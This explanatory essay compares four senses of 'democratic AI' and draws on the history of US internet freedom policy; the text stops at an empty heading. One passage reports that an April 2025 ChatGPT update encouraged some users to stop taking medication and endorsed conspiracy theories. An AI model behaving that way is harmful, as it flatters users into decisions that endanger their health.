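# What "democratic AI" means: who uses the phrase, in which sense, and whether the senses agree

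## Four meanings of "democratic AI"

Governments and AI companies use "democratic AI" in at least four senses, and OpenAI's May 2025 offer to help countries build on "democratic AI rails" could be read in any of them. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was proposing to help foreign governments build data centres at home, to supply their citizens with a ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, and to set up a fund for local start-ups. This could count as democratic because a democracy's companies build the infrastructure, because the chatbot respects free speech, because citizens have a say in how it behaves, or because a great many people get to use it. The announcement includes wording that supports each reading in turn: "continued US-led AI leadership", "long-standing democratic principles", "global democratic input to shape AI" and "broad distribution of the benefits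 of AI".

Under each meaning, calling AI democratic is a claim that can be checked, but each claim needs different facts. No meaning implies another by definition, so it takes evidence to tell whether AI that is democratic in one sense is also democratic in another.

### The four senses

Democratic provenance means that a democratic country, or a company based in one, built, owns or hosts the AI. When OpenAI set out its approach to security for the same programme, it wrote of a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI", where "democratic" adds little to "U.S.-built". One can test such a claim by checking who built the system, who owns it and where it runs, and whether those places are democracies. The answers can differ for a single product. If an American firm runs an American model in a data centre in the Gulf, the builder and owner are in one country but the machines are under the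 law of another, and anyone who calls the result democratic has to say which of the two counts.

"Democratic values in behaviour" means that an AI's answers and refusals reflect liberal values such as free speech, equal rights and limits on state power. Axios, in *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), used the phrase this way when it described the offer as promoting AI "rooted in democratic, rather than authoritarian, values". This can be tested by asking the model to criticise a head of state, for example, or by comparing its accounts of a protest movement in Chinese and in English. It is harder to say whose version of the values should be the standard. OpenAI promised each partner country a ChatGPT adapted to its culture, and The Preamble, in *The Myth of "Democratic AI"*, objected that the company had not explained who would define the local values, the governments asking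 for the adaptation or OpenAI and the American officials approving it. In February 2026 OpenAI added to its original announcement a link to the principles it follows when it localises ChatGPT.

It is easy to confuse where an AI was made with the values it reflects. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the right policy could ensure that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevails over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Each phrase pairs a nationality with a set of values, as though the nationality determined the values. If an American model refused to discuss a protest and a Chinese model discussed it freely, one would have to choose between origin and values in deciding which to call democratic.

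Democratic input means that the public or its representatives help decide how companies and governments build and use AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reserves the phrase "democratic AI" for systems whose development, governance and alignment (the work of making a model behave as people intend) democratic processes substantially influenced or fully controlled. The paper counts a process as democratic if the participants stand as equals at some essential stage of the decision. Elections qualify, and so do citizens' assemblies, in which groups chosen by lot to mirror the population study a question and make recommendations. In one early example of democratic input, the AI company Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for a model to follow.

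The test for democratic input is how far the public's answer binds. Ovadya and colleagues grade this from level 0 to level 5, using rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people as an example. At level 0 a company writes the rules alone. At level 1 a public panel makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes. At level 2 the panel writes the actual rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them through a procedure it set beforehand. At level 3 the company has no veto. At level 4 the company commits in advance to hold a binding process whenever certain conditions arise, such as the planned release of a new model. At level 5 the public bodies also decide when and how such processes take place. The useful question about any consultation is therefore what would have happened if the public had given an answer the company disliked. An ordinary law from an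 elected parliament does well on this test. Laws are easy to overlook here because AI labs tend to define democracy as deliberation among people chosen by lot, which is only one aspect of it, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* points out.

Wide distribution concerns how many people or countries can use, build, control or profit from AI. Microsoft announced an effort to "democratize" AI in this sense by taking it out of the ivory towers, and Stability AI, which makes an image generator, has the motto "AI by the people, for the people". *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives both examples and sorts the industry's talk of "AI democratisation" into use, development, profits and governance. Seger and colleagues note that people spoke the same way of 3D printers in the early 2010s, meaning that the public could get the machines and run them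 more easily. Testing such a claim means counting separately for each item, because a billion people may use a chatbot that a handful of companies own.

Some scholars would rather not call this democratic. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Sætra and colleagues, 2022) warns that AI researchers were weakening the word by applying it to their work on voting methods and to open-source code. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish their own usage from the one that means making AI open and accessible. Companies mix the two senses. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lists "Democratization" first, and under it asks that everyone have access to AI and that key decisions be made through democratic processes as well as by AI labs. By June 2026, in the list that opens OpenAI's public policy agenda, the entry had shrunk to one sentence about keeping power out of "the hands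 of the few".

### Which countries count as democracies

Calling AI democratic because of where it was made requires a list of democracies, and calling it democratic because of its values requires some account of those values. In an electoral democracy, people choose their rulers in free and fair multiparty elections, with universal suffrage and enough freedom of speech and association to make the contest meaningful. A liberal democracy also limits the winners' power through civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that can check the executive. Countries that fail the electoral standard are autocracies. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair, while closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive.

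These definitions come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey by V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that draws on the judgement of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. (This Altman is the political scientist David Altman, not Sam Altman of OpenAI.) The report counts 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies in the world at the end of 2025. It classes Taiwan as a liberal democracy, India as an electoral autocracy, and China and the United Arab Emirates as closed autocracies.

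The United States dropped out of the liberal democracies in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, and is now an electoral democracy on this measure. An American model therefore still has democratic provenance if the standard is free elections, but not if it is liberal democracy. Nord and colleagues mark the United States as a country that could belong in the higher class. Their scores are uncertain for other countries too, as 13 of the democracies might be autocracies and 8 of the autocracies might be democracies. Before this score appeared, and days after OpenAI's offer, Hendrix (2025) asked in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* whether a close partnership with the American government was the best way to spread democratic AI while democracy faltered at home.

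V-Dem's measure of democracy is open to dispute. The University of Technology Sydney's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026) notes that even China claims to be a democracy. V-Dem itself scores five kinds of democracy (electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian), though it bases its headline ratings on the electoral and liberal ones. Part of the disagreement over "democratic AI" seems to come from these existing differences over what democracy means. Someone who thinks of democracy mainly as participation will look for democratic input, while someone who thinks of it as equality will probably care more about wide distribution.

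Democracy can also mean democracy among states, in which each government has an equal say in world affairs, however it came to power. Chinese officials ask for this under the name "democratization of international relations". It differs from democracy among people, in which each person has an equal part in choosing a government. V-Dem classes 92 of 179 countries and territories as autocracies, so autocracies would hold a bare majority in a body where each country or territory had one vote. The averages in the *Democracy Report* also depend on whether countries or people are counted. The world's level of democracy has fallen back to that of 1995 if each country counts equally, and to that of 1978 if each person does. Nord and colleagues put more weight on the count by person because democracy is rule by the people.

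### Models, weights and computing power

Claims about who can use or control AI often depend on what a company hands over. A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It learns to do this from data instead of following rules written out by programmers. What it learns is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that fix the strength of the connections inside the program. Training adjusts these numbers over and over. In the vocabulary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT is a system, meaning one or more models combined with a chat window and other parts.

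An open-weights model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Open source usually means that the training data and code are included too, though people still dispute exactly what it requires. Many companies keep their weights private and let customers send questions to the company's computers. Weights can leak, because they are stored in files that people can copy. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved case by case, and somebody leaked them within about a week.

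Having the weights is mainly useful for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a task, a language or a set of rules. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) singles out weights because they are the product of a very costly training process and whoever holds them can reshape the model's behaviour extensively. This complicates some of the tests above. Researchers who examine the political answers of an open-weights model learn about the copy they examined, but a ministry or a school may be running a copy that somebody has retrained. Fine-tuning can also make it unclear whose model it is. For example, a European firm could download the weights that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released for its R1 model and train the model to its own rules.

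Computing power, or compute, means the chips, software and data centres needed to train and run models. Compute cannot be downloaded, which helps to explain why so much of OpenAI's offer concerned buildings. Few can afford the compute needed to run a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable models. A country with no frontier lab and only modest data centres can still run open-weights models, which tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

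### AI in the service of democracy

Many people work on using AI to make democracy function better. Sætra's *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy* distinguishes this from governing AI democratically. Schneier and Sanders (2025) give examples in *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide*. The Japanese party Team Mirai is building an app that lets constituents comment on bills before the legislature and uses AI to organise the comments. In California, the non-profit newsroom CalMatters uses AI to search politicians' votes, speeches and campaign contributions for anomalies that a journalist might follow up, such as a changed vote after a large donation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) covers AI's effects on democratic institutions more broadly, including the harm that faked videos may do in elections.

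A tool can serve democracy without being democratic in any of the four senses, so these uses are a different subject from democratic AI. For example, a parliament could use a closed model from an autocracy to summarise citizens' letters, and the summaries might be excellent. Schneier and Sanders worry that American technology giants make most of the core AI technology and that the public has no say in the choices that go into it. They propose "public AI" under democratic control. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released with open data, code and weights. Apertus counts as democratic AI, which the Japanese app need not.

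The subjects do overlap when citizens use an AI tool to deliberate about AI itself. Even then, whether the tool helped them deliberate is a separate question from whether their decision bound anybody. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* addresses the second question, complaining that some of those who bring democratic tools to AI want legitimacy for it without any real accountability.

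The four senses call for different tests, and the evidence for each comes from different places:

| Sense | Question that tests it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic provenance | Who built, owns and hosts the AI, and are those countries democracies? | Ownership, location of data centres, ratings such as V-Dem's |
| Democratic values in behaviour | What does the model answer, and what does it refuse, on rights and state power? | The same questions put to many models, in several languages |
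| Democratic input | Would the public's answer have counted if those in charge had disliked it? | Laws, the terms of consultations, what changed afterwards |
| Wide distribution | How many people and countries can use, build, control or profit from AI? | Figures on use, open-weights releases, computing power and revenue |

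## Whether one meaning should bring the others

People who call AI democratic in one sense often expect it to be democratic in the others. A minister who buys an American model may assume it will discuss politics freely, and a company that gives its chatbot away may believe it has spread power. They could be right, but each expectation depends on a further assumption about how companies, governments or voters behave.

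### Access against public choice

Seger and colleagues showed in 2023 that the senses can conflict. They distinguish the democratisation of use, development, profits and governance. More than 1,000 volunteers democratised development when they spent a year making BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. A company could democratise profits through a "windfall clause", a binding commitment to donate part of any profits above a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means sharing influence over decisions about use, development and profits with the people they affect. The first three kinds are forms of wide distribution, and the fourth is democratic input. The scheme doesn't cover democratic provenance or democratic values in behaviour.

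The meanings conflict when the public wants less access. If voters decide that only a few institutions should hold a model, carrying out their decision democratises governance but restricts development. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, and someone could use it to find toxins for chemical weapons. The public might reasonably license a few laboratories to run it and ask that everyone get the medicines.

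They conclude that wider use, development and profits are good only if they fit the interests and values of the people they affect, so governance takes precedence. They also say that a speaker who just means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility". However, this ranking helps only when some democratic process has taken place. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, warned against letting "a centralised, unelected entity" control the most powerful technology. He used this to justify giving away his company's image generator, but Stability AI was also unelected, and it made that decision for everyone.

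### From a democratic country to a liberal model

OpenAI's phrase about American AI "built on democratic principles" relies on inferring a model's behaviour from where it was developed, and there is a decent argument for doing so. A developer in a liberal democracy can let its model criticise the president without risking prison, and journalists and competitors are free to expose a model that hides embarrassing facts. A developer under a censor has a strong incentive to make its model refuse political questions. We would therefore expect models from democracies to answer such questions more freely on average.

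The inference holds only if the company uses its freedom for liberal ends. But a liberal constitution mainly restrains the state, and freedom of speech allows a firm to build an even-handed assistant or one that insults a religion or flatters the firm's owner. A company may also adapt its model to a foreign government's censorship rules to get a valuable contract. Even these illiberal models would still be democratic in the sense that they were made in a democracy.

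The inference also assumes that the government doesn't interfere with the model's answers. Henry Farrell, the political scientist who writes Programmable Mutter, points to the Trump administration's executive order against "woke AI" as part of an effort to turn language models into "political-cultural chokepoints". Elected governments, too, can put pressure on what a model says. The argument therefore supports only a tendency across many models, which researchers would have to measure, and not a conclusion about any single model.

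### From a democratic country to control by voters

A second inference from provenance is that voters can hold the makers to account. Companies in a democracy must obey laws that elected representatives pass and courts enforce, and voters can vote out a government that lets a company do harm, whereas a company in an autocracy answers to rulers whom voters can't remove.

For this to work, lawmakers have to use their power in time. Seger and colleagues trace the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill largely to BP's cost-cutting decisions. BP was a British company drilling in American waters, and it took the risks even though two democracies had power over it. Their institutions could punish the company afterwards, but they had not controlled the decisions that led to the spill. An essay from Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin, asks who funds AI research, who owns the data and who decides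 what counts as progress, and urges the public to resist when companies present such decisions as purely technical.

The people affected also have to be among the voters. A nurse in Nairobi whose hospital uses an American model has no vote in American elections. Seger and colleagues accept that existing democratic institutions work only for decisions that stay within the borders of democratic societies.

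Still, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, thinks ordinary democratic institutions are the right ones to govern AI. He argues that people can demand a democratic justification from a system that coerces them, affects their lives pervasively or organises social cooperation. States do all three, but AI has such force only inside an institution such as a tax office or an insurer, which democracies already govern. He would have elected bodies settle broad matters such as performance standards and experts decide details such as which data to train on.

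He also argues that if governments and companies did add more public participation, it would duplicate existing structures. Better-off people would dominate it, because it would take time and money, which the most marginalised people have least of. It would bring moral blind spots of its own, and it would be the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that prompted the call. He would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

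Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply that some AI does have pervasive effects of its own, because social media feeds and search engines could not exist without their algorithms. They also cite the systems that Dutch authorities used to detect welfare fraud and Austria used to profile job-seekers. Such systems are coercive, and civil servants often introduce them without any decision by elected politicians.

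Wielinga and Buijsman also have a more basic reason for wanting participation. Some of its defenders point to results. For example, *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* argues that local knowledge makes AI more effective and less harmful. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that this argument fails wherever experts get better results alone. They prefer to base the case for participation on the relations between people. Following the political theorist Iris Marion Young, they say that people are dominated when others set the conditions of their lives and they have no say in return, which would be wrong even if the outcome were good.

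Wielinga and Buijsman cite as evidence a 2019 experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants did not think the algorithm was fairer when it was explained to them, but they did when they could discuss and change the result. Even so, 80% of the groups left it as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman take the experiment as a sign that people value being heard, but admit that participants may have seen that the division could not be improved. They also suggest paying people to offset the demands of participating, and concede that those who are too ill or overburdened to take part will need another form of representation.

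This disagreement is mostly about private services, such as search engines and chatbots, because Himmelreich's more democratic administration would deal with the Dutch fraud systems, which were the work of an administration. A parliament could regulate private services without convening citizens' panels, but until it regulates them, their users live under rules they had no part in making. Broad and detailed decisions are also hard to separate. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the choice of a training objective, which looks like a detail, can determine the balance between accuracy, safety, fairness and cost.

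Supporters of participation also see limits to it. *Power to the People?* (2022) warns that exercises convened by private companies cannot substitute for democratic politics, and that companies may use them to co-opt their critics. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

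### From public input to liberal rules

There are grounds to hope that if ordinary people wrote the rules for a model, the rules would be liberal. People who must live under a rule have a reason to protect themselves from its abuse. A panel chosen by lot will usually include members of minorities, who can explain what a proposal would do to them, and deliberation requires everyone to give reasons that others might accept.

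But this assumes that the participants want liberal rules, or that something stops them from choosing illiberal ones. A majority could sincerely vote that a chatbot should refuse to explain a minority's religion. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, contrasts liberal democracy, which keeps Christians from forcing others to go to church, with what he calls homogenising democracy, which looks for the majority's true values, arranges all of society around them and pushes dissenters to go along. A company that surveys the public and trains its model on the most popular answers risks building the homogenising kind.

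Saetra and colleagues raise a similar objection to a research project called "Democratic AI", in which an algorithm designed ways of sharing out money and people voted for the one they preferred. They argue that democracy involves more than majority voting and finding the most popular policy.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, makes the problem exact. Bachmann and colleagues use it to describe what they call collective control of AI. They treat a model as a function f that receives an input X, such as a question, together with the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders, and returns an outcome Y:

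f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

By stakeholders they mean everyone affected, often the whole public, and they leave out the company that controls the model because it decides what f is. The theory then offers conditions that a fair f might satisfy:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference whose preference is whose.
- Participation: nobody gets a worse outcome by stating a preference than by staying silent.
- The majority criterion: if most stakeholders prefer one available answer to another, the model does not give the other.
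- Pareto efficiency: the model does not give an answer if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

A model that ignores everybody satisfies the anonymity condition, since it treats them all alike. Many current systems have no channel for stakeholders' preferences, and Bachmann and colleagues suggest that this may be a more extreme form of dictatorship than a voting rule that always follows one voter. They propose measuring how often a model breaks each condition, for example by comparing its answers with and without stakeholders' input.

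Suppose 100 stakeholders consider a question about a minority's religious festival. Sixty want an answer that mocks the festival and forty want a neutral description. The majority criterion rules out the neutral answer. Pareto efficiency rules out neither, because each answer is better for somebody. Anonymity doesn't help the forty, because it only ensures that each person counts equally. Bachmann and colleagues also discuss proportional fairness, under which a group with 40% of stakeholders should be able to influence at least 40% of the decisions. This might give the minority its way on four such questions out of ten, whereas a right would protect it on all ten.

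One can avoid the result by including rights in the definition of democratic input, and Seger and colleagues list constitutional protections for minorities among the possible democratic processes. The public's rules would then be liberal, but only because somebody had barred the public from making certain choices. Bachmann and colleagues present social choice as a tool for analysis and do not claim that democracy consists only of adding up preferences.

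### From wide use to shared control

Everyday examples give some support to the belief that wide distribution spreads power. Someone with little schooling can use a chatbot to write a formal complaint that an official will take seriously. People far from Silicon Valley can adapt an open-weights model to needs its makers never thought of, and Mostaque argued that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. Outsiders with access can also find faults a company missed or did not disclose.

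Calling AI democratic because many people can use it treats being able to use a tool as a share in controlling it. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, objects that a company leases access to users and keeps the control. He compares large models to nuclear power, which only powerful organisations can run. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* likewise holds that access only partly realises democratic ideals, because democracy centres on a fair and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern.

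Rehak extends his point to models that people can run for themselves, because their users still lack the means to create new ones. He seems to go too far here. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model after its maker loses interest, and can retrain it against the maker's wishes. This gives them real control over one model but no say in what the company builds next. Users of a hosted chatbot lack even that control. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the default model for most ChatGPT users, and the new version encouraged some people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Hundreds of millions of users had no vote on the change, which OpenAI reversed about a week later after users complained loudly online.

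### Withdrawing consent after release

Dai, Raji and colleagues draw a general lesson from this episode in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026; first version 2025). Most research on democratic AI asks how the public might shape a model before its release, much as voters shape a government at an election. They think this analogy is incomplete because a government needs the consent of the governed for as long as it rules, and the governed must be able to withdraw it. By the same reasoning, people need a way to object collectively to an AI system once it is in use.

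Dai and colleagues propose a system in which people affected by an AI system report bad experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns in them lead to action. They model it on the US database of adverse reactions to vaccines. Doctors had noticed heart inflammation in individual patients after covid vaccination, and analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the added risk fell on younger men. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints taken together.

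A report is weaker than a withdrawal of consent, however, because the company can carry on regardless. Dai and colleagues accept that a company running its own reporting system might ignore the results. After the Mozilla foundation gathered evidence from volunteers that YouTube's algorithm recommended many videos they regretted watching, YouTube never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm in response. Pooled data on the pay of ride-hailing drivers did lead to legislation, but the power to compel companies came from the lawmakers. The argument from consent therefore seems to require something stronger than reporting, such as a regulator with the power to order a model's withdrawal.

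Bachmann and colleagues would give the public power earlier. Stakeholders would agree on thresholds that a system must meet before anyone may deploy it, such as a maximum level of bias in software that screens job applicants. Setting each threshold at the median of the proposed numbers would limit the influence of a few extreme proposals. The scheme does not cover monitoring after release, so the two proposals apply to different stages and a country could adopt both.

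Public consent to open-weights models is hard to revoke. If a public approves the release of a model's weights and later regrets it, nobody can collect all the copies. So the kind of distribution that gives users the most control is also the hardest for a public to reverse.

### One sense at a time

Because being democratic in one sense doesn't guarantee being democratic in another, a model could be democratic in only one. Four hypothetical versions of an assistant that answers questions about politics and law illustrate this.

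In the first case, a company in a liberal democracy builds, owns and hosts the assistant. It sells access to a few hundred officials of a foreign government, and at their request the assistant refuses to discuss the opposition. No law or consultation has shaped the assistant's rules. The assistant is democratic only in its origin.

The second version comes from a state laboratory in a closed autocracy, where fifty researchers use it. Its engineers trained it on a broad range of foreign texts, and nobody has censored it because nobody expects outsiders to see it. It will criticise any ruler and defend the rights of any minority. Its behaviour reflects democratic values, but the public has never heard of it.

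As an example of democratic input alone, suppose that a city in an autocracy lets a panel of residents, chosen by lot, write binding rules for an assistant that only its two hundred clerks will use. The panel votes that the assistant should tell the clerks nothing favourable about an unpopular sect. Seger and colleagues observe that this kind of deliberation has gained footholds even in authoritarian countries. Still, this case is the hardest to make convincing, because if residents fear punishment for the wrong answer, their vote is not really their own. Democratic input therefore appears to need at least some freedom of speech among the participants, whatever the model is allowed to say.

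In the last version, a company in the same autocracy writes the rules alone, trains the assistant to praise the ruler and publishes its weights for free. A billion people use it, and thousands of firms abroad build products on it. In the form the company releases, at least, it is democratic only in being widely distributed. Some of those firms will probably train the praise out of their copies, which would then pass a second test that the original fails.

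## The earlier promise of internet freedom

The idea that a democracy can spread democracy by exporting its technology predates talk of democratic AI. From the late 1990s until 2016, American governments promoted an open internet abroad, partly in the hope that it would weaken dictatorships. This policy of "internet freedom" resembles today's offers of AI in that American companies dominated the technology, and American officials saw liberal values in it and expected good political effects once enough people used it. Enough time has passed to compare those expectations of the internet with what happened.

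### The case for a liberating internet

Ira Magaziner, who ran internet policy under President Bill Clinton, reasoned that dictators depend on controlling information, and that the internet would make this difficult in the short run and impossible in the long run. Clinton joked in 2000 that China's efforts to control the internet were like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. Because his administration thought censorship would fail, it did little to fight it. George W. Bush's administration then set up a $500,000 grant programme for ways to get around censorship, and Barack Obama's spent at least $105 million on such work, according to the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith's *The Failure of Internet Freedom* (2018).

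The best-known statement of the policy is a speech that Hillary Clinton, Obama's Secretary of State, gave in January 2010. In *Internet Freedom*, Clinton (2010) said that new technologies do not take sides in the struggle for freedom, but that the United States does. She compared them to steel, which can be used to build hospitals or machine guns. A network that helps a protest movement can also help a government crush it. She did not claim that the internet frees people by itself, but she thought it would help if governments let them use it. She proposed a "freedom to connect", meaning that no government should keep people from the internet, from websites or from each other. Where governments did so anyway, the State Department would help people get around the restrictions. It was already doing this work in more than 40 countries, paying for software that evades censorship and for training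 in how to use it safely.

Clinton also made an economic argument. She said a connection to the world's networks was like "an on-ramp to modernity", and warned that countries that restricted information risked walling themselves off from the next century's progress. If she was right, dictators would eventually have to choose between censorship and growth.

A few months later the political scientist Larry Diamond (2010), in *Liberation Technology*, gave the idea a more scholarly form. He uses the term for any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom. Such technology can widen the range of news people see, help them record abuses by officials, and help them organise. His main example for news is Malaysiakini, an online paper that two Malaysian journalists founded in 1999 with about $9,000 of their own money, when the government and the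 ruling coalition dominated print and broadcasting. In March 2008 the coalition lost its two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time since independence. By July of that year Malaysiakini was the country's most visited news site. For organising, he points to the Philippines in 2001, when text messages helped bring more than a million people to the protests that forced President Joseph Estrada from office.

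Diamond was cautious about crediting the internet with democratic change. He thought that if Malaysia became a democracy, it would mainly be because the opposition united and the government blundered. He recalled that people once expected the telegraph to bring peace, and he described how China, Iran and Belarus had learned to filter the internet and track down dissidents. Yet a year after the Iranian regime crushed enormous protests, he also wrote that the internet was giving Iranians the knowledge and the ability to organise that would eventually bring down autocracy there.

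Governments also made promises to each other. In 2011 the United States helped found the Freedom Online Coalition, which grew to more than 40 governments. TechRadar's *Americans should be concerned* quotes its aim of a world where digital technology "reinforces human rights, democracy, and the rule of law". In April 2022 the United States and about 60 partners issued the Declaration for the Future of the Internet. They promised to protect human rights, privacy and the free flow of information, to make connections affordable, and to share the running of the internet among governments, companies and civil society. EPIC's *White House Announces "Declaration for the Future of the Internet"* (2022) notes that this commitment was political and had no legal force.

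The tone had become defensive by then. *Joint Declaration for the "Future of the Internet"* (Marañon, 2022) describes the Declaration as a response to "rising digital authoritarianism", whereas Magaziner had expected authoritarian control to collapse. Even a group of friendly countries was hard to reconcile with the goal of one internet for everybody. The Internet Governance Project (2022) had warned that the plan in an earlier, leaked draft might help to split the internet, but it found the final text very different.

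### The charges against it

Evgeny Morozov, the best-known pessimist, argued in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that autocrats could use the same technologies for much more sinister goals, as Rød and Weidmann summarise him in *Empowering activists or autocrats?* (2015). Besides censoring the internet, governments can use it to spread propaganda, as Hugo Chávez did on Twitter in Venezuela, and to find out who reads or writes criticism of them.

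Morozov also thought that American support could backfire. During the Iranian protests of 2009, a State Department official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance that might have cut off its Iranian users. Morozov argued that this confirmed Iranian officials' suspicion that the internet was a tool of Western power for bringing about regime change. A democracy that promotes a technology as democratic can therefore make it less useful to dissidents.

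Goldsmith adds that Washington broke its own rules. In her speech, Clinton condemned attacks on computer networks but also praised tools for evading foreign censorship, which the censoring governments regarded as attacks on their networks. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency was collecting communications around the world, partly by demanding data from companies such as Google and Facebook. The agency also appeared to be secretly undermining the encryption that the State Department was recommending to dissidents.

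Internet freedom combined opposition to censorship with opposition to regulating internet business, and opposition to regulation came first. According to a reply to Goldsmith from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Magaziner said that if he had a magic wand he would choose "a complete deregulation". Goldsmith also describes how the policy enriched large American firms, which won huge shares of the world market, in some cases approaching monopoly. Officials were open about the commercial motive. Clinton told her audience that information freedom was "good for business", and a State Department fact sheet on the speech listed economic growth first among the reasons for it, ahead of building democratic societies.

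The political claim can be true despite a commercial motive, but the motive matters when profit and principle conflict, as they did in China. American firms there accepted censorship and surveillance they would not have tolerated at home. The US government let them, perhaps because it feared that pressuring the Chinese government would bring retaliation against American companies. After Clinton's speech, an audience member asked what the State Department would do if the Chinese authorities jailed an American firm's local staff for resisting demands for information. Clinton offered only to speak out on such cases and hold frank talks with the Chinese government.

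Her economic warning has not held up either. By 2018 China had nearly 800 million internet users and four of the world's largest internet companies, behind a firewall that blocked Google, Facebook and Twitter. Goldsmith concedes that the commercial half of the policy worked for almost two decades, and he credits it for the growth of the global internet. But he calls the aim of ending censorship "delusional", because any government can coerce the companies inside its borders.

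Democracies resisted the American version of freedom too. European regulators pressed American firms to remove hate speech that is legal in the United States, fined Google $2.7 billion for abusing its power in search, and wrote strict privacy rules. Goldsmith calls the American conception of free speech a global outlier. If he is right, some of the values that American officials presented as the internet's democratic values were specifically American, and other democracies had good democratic reasons to reject them.

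Some of his critics think he ties the ideal too closely to Washington. David Kaye, in a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people around the world want freedom online regardless of American policy, and that the ideals behind this demand are not particularly American. On this view, the programme could fail without discrediting the ideal. *Internet Freedom Without Imperialism*, another reply from the institute, criticises Washington for opposing foreign limits on speech while letting powerful American companies impose their own, such as Facebook's rule that users must register under their real names.

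### Students with an uncensored internet

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment in Beijing to test whether access to the uncensored internet changes minds. They recruited about 1,800 university students, 331 of whom already used tools to get around China's firewall. They randomly chose 963 of the others to receive a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools, worth $25 a month. The remaining 513 did not receive one.

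Starting in December 2015, Chen and Yang also encouraged 650 of the students with access to read foreign news. They sent newsletters for two months that introduced blocked news sites and showed how differently those sites reported sensitive events. For the next two months they sent quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find only on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. They sent the same material to another 328 students without the tool, to test whether encouragement alone changed anyone's views. The software recorded which foreign websites the students with access visited.

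Access alone had little effect. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that nearly half of the students who received only a tool for bypassing censorship never used it, and fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news. Students who also received encouragement, including payments, went from almost no time on the *New York Times* site to an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free subscription to the tool ended, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to renew it.

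Those who read the news came to know more about censored events, trust the government less, and expect slower economic growth. They were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest. Chen and Yang ranked all the students on a combined measure of knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and intended behaviour, and found that access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th. Some of the knowledge also spread. If a student had learned of a sensitive event from foreign news, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

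Chen and Yang put these figures into a simple model of the whole student population. Giving everybody free access would not spread sensitive news widely, because too few people would look for it and they would tell too few others. Giving everybody the encouragement as well would eventually inform nearly all students. Censorship in China therefore seems to rely partly on people not knowing what they are missing, so free software alone would do little to weaken it, but a good advertising campaign might. In a summary by the American Economic Association (2019), Yang said, "We need to tell people where to look."

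The students in the experiment were young, educated and all in one city, so other Chinese people might react differently. Most of the outcomes are survey answers, and students might have hidden their opinions. Chen and Yang tested for this by letting half of the students express distrust of the central government in a way that concealed each individual's answer. About 70% of them expressed distrust, compared with 69% of those asked directly, so fear doesn't seem to have distorted the answers much. Chen and Yang have made their data public, but nobody appears to have published a re-analysis. The experiment couldn't test how a government would respond if millions of people began to read foreign news.

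### Countries that went online

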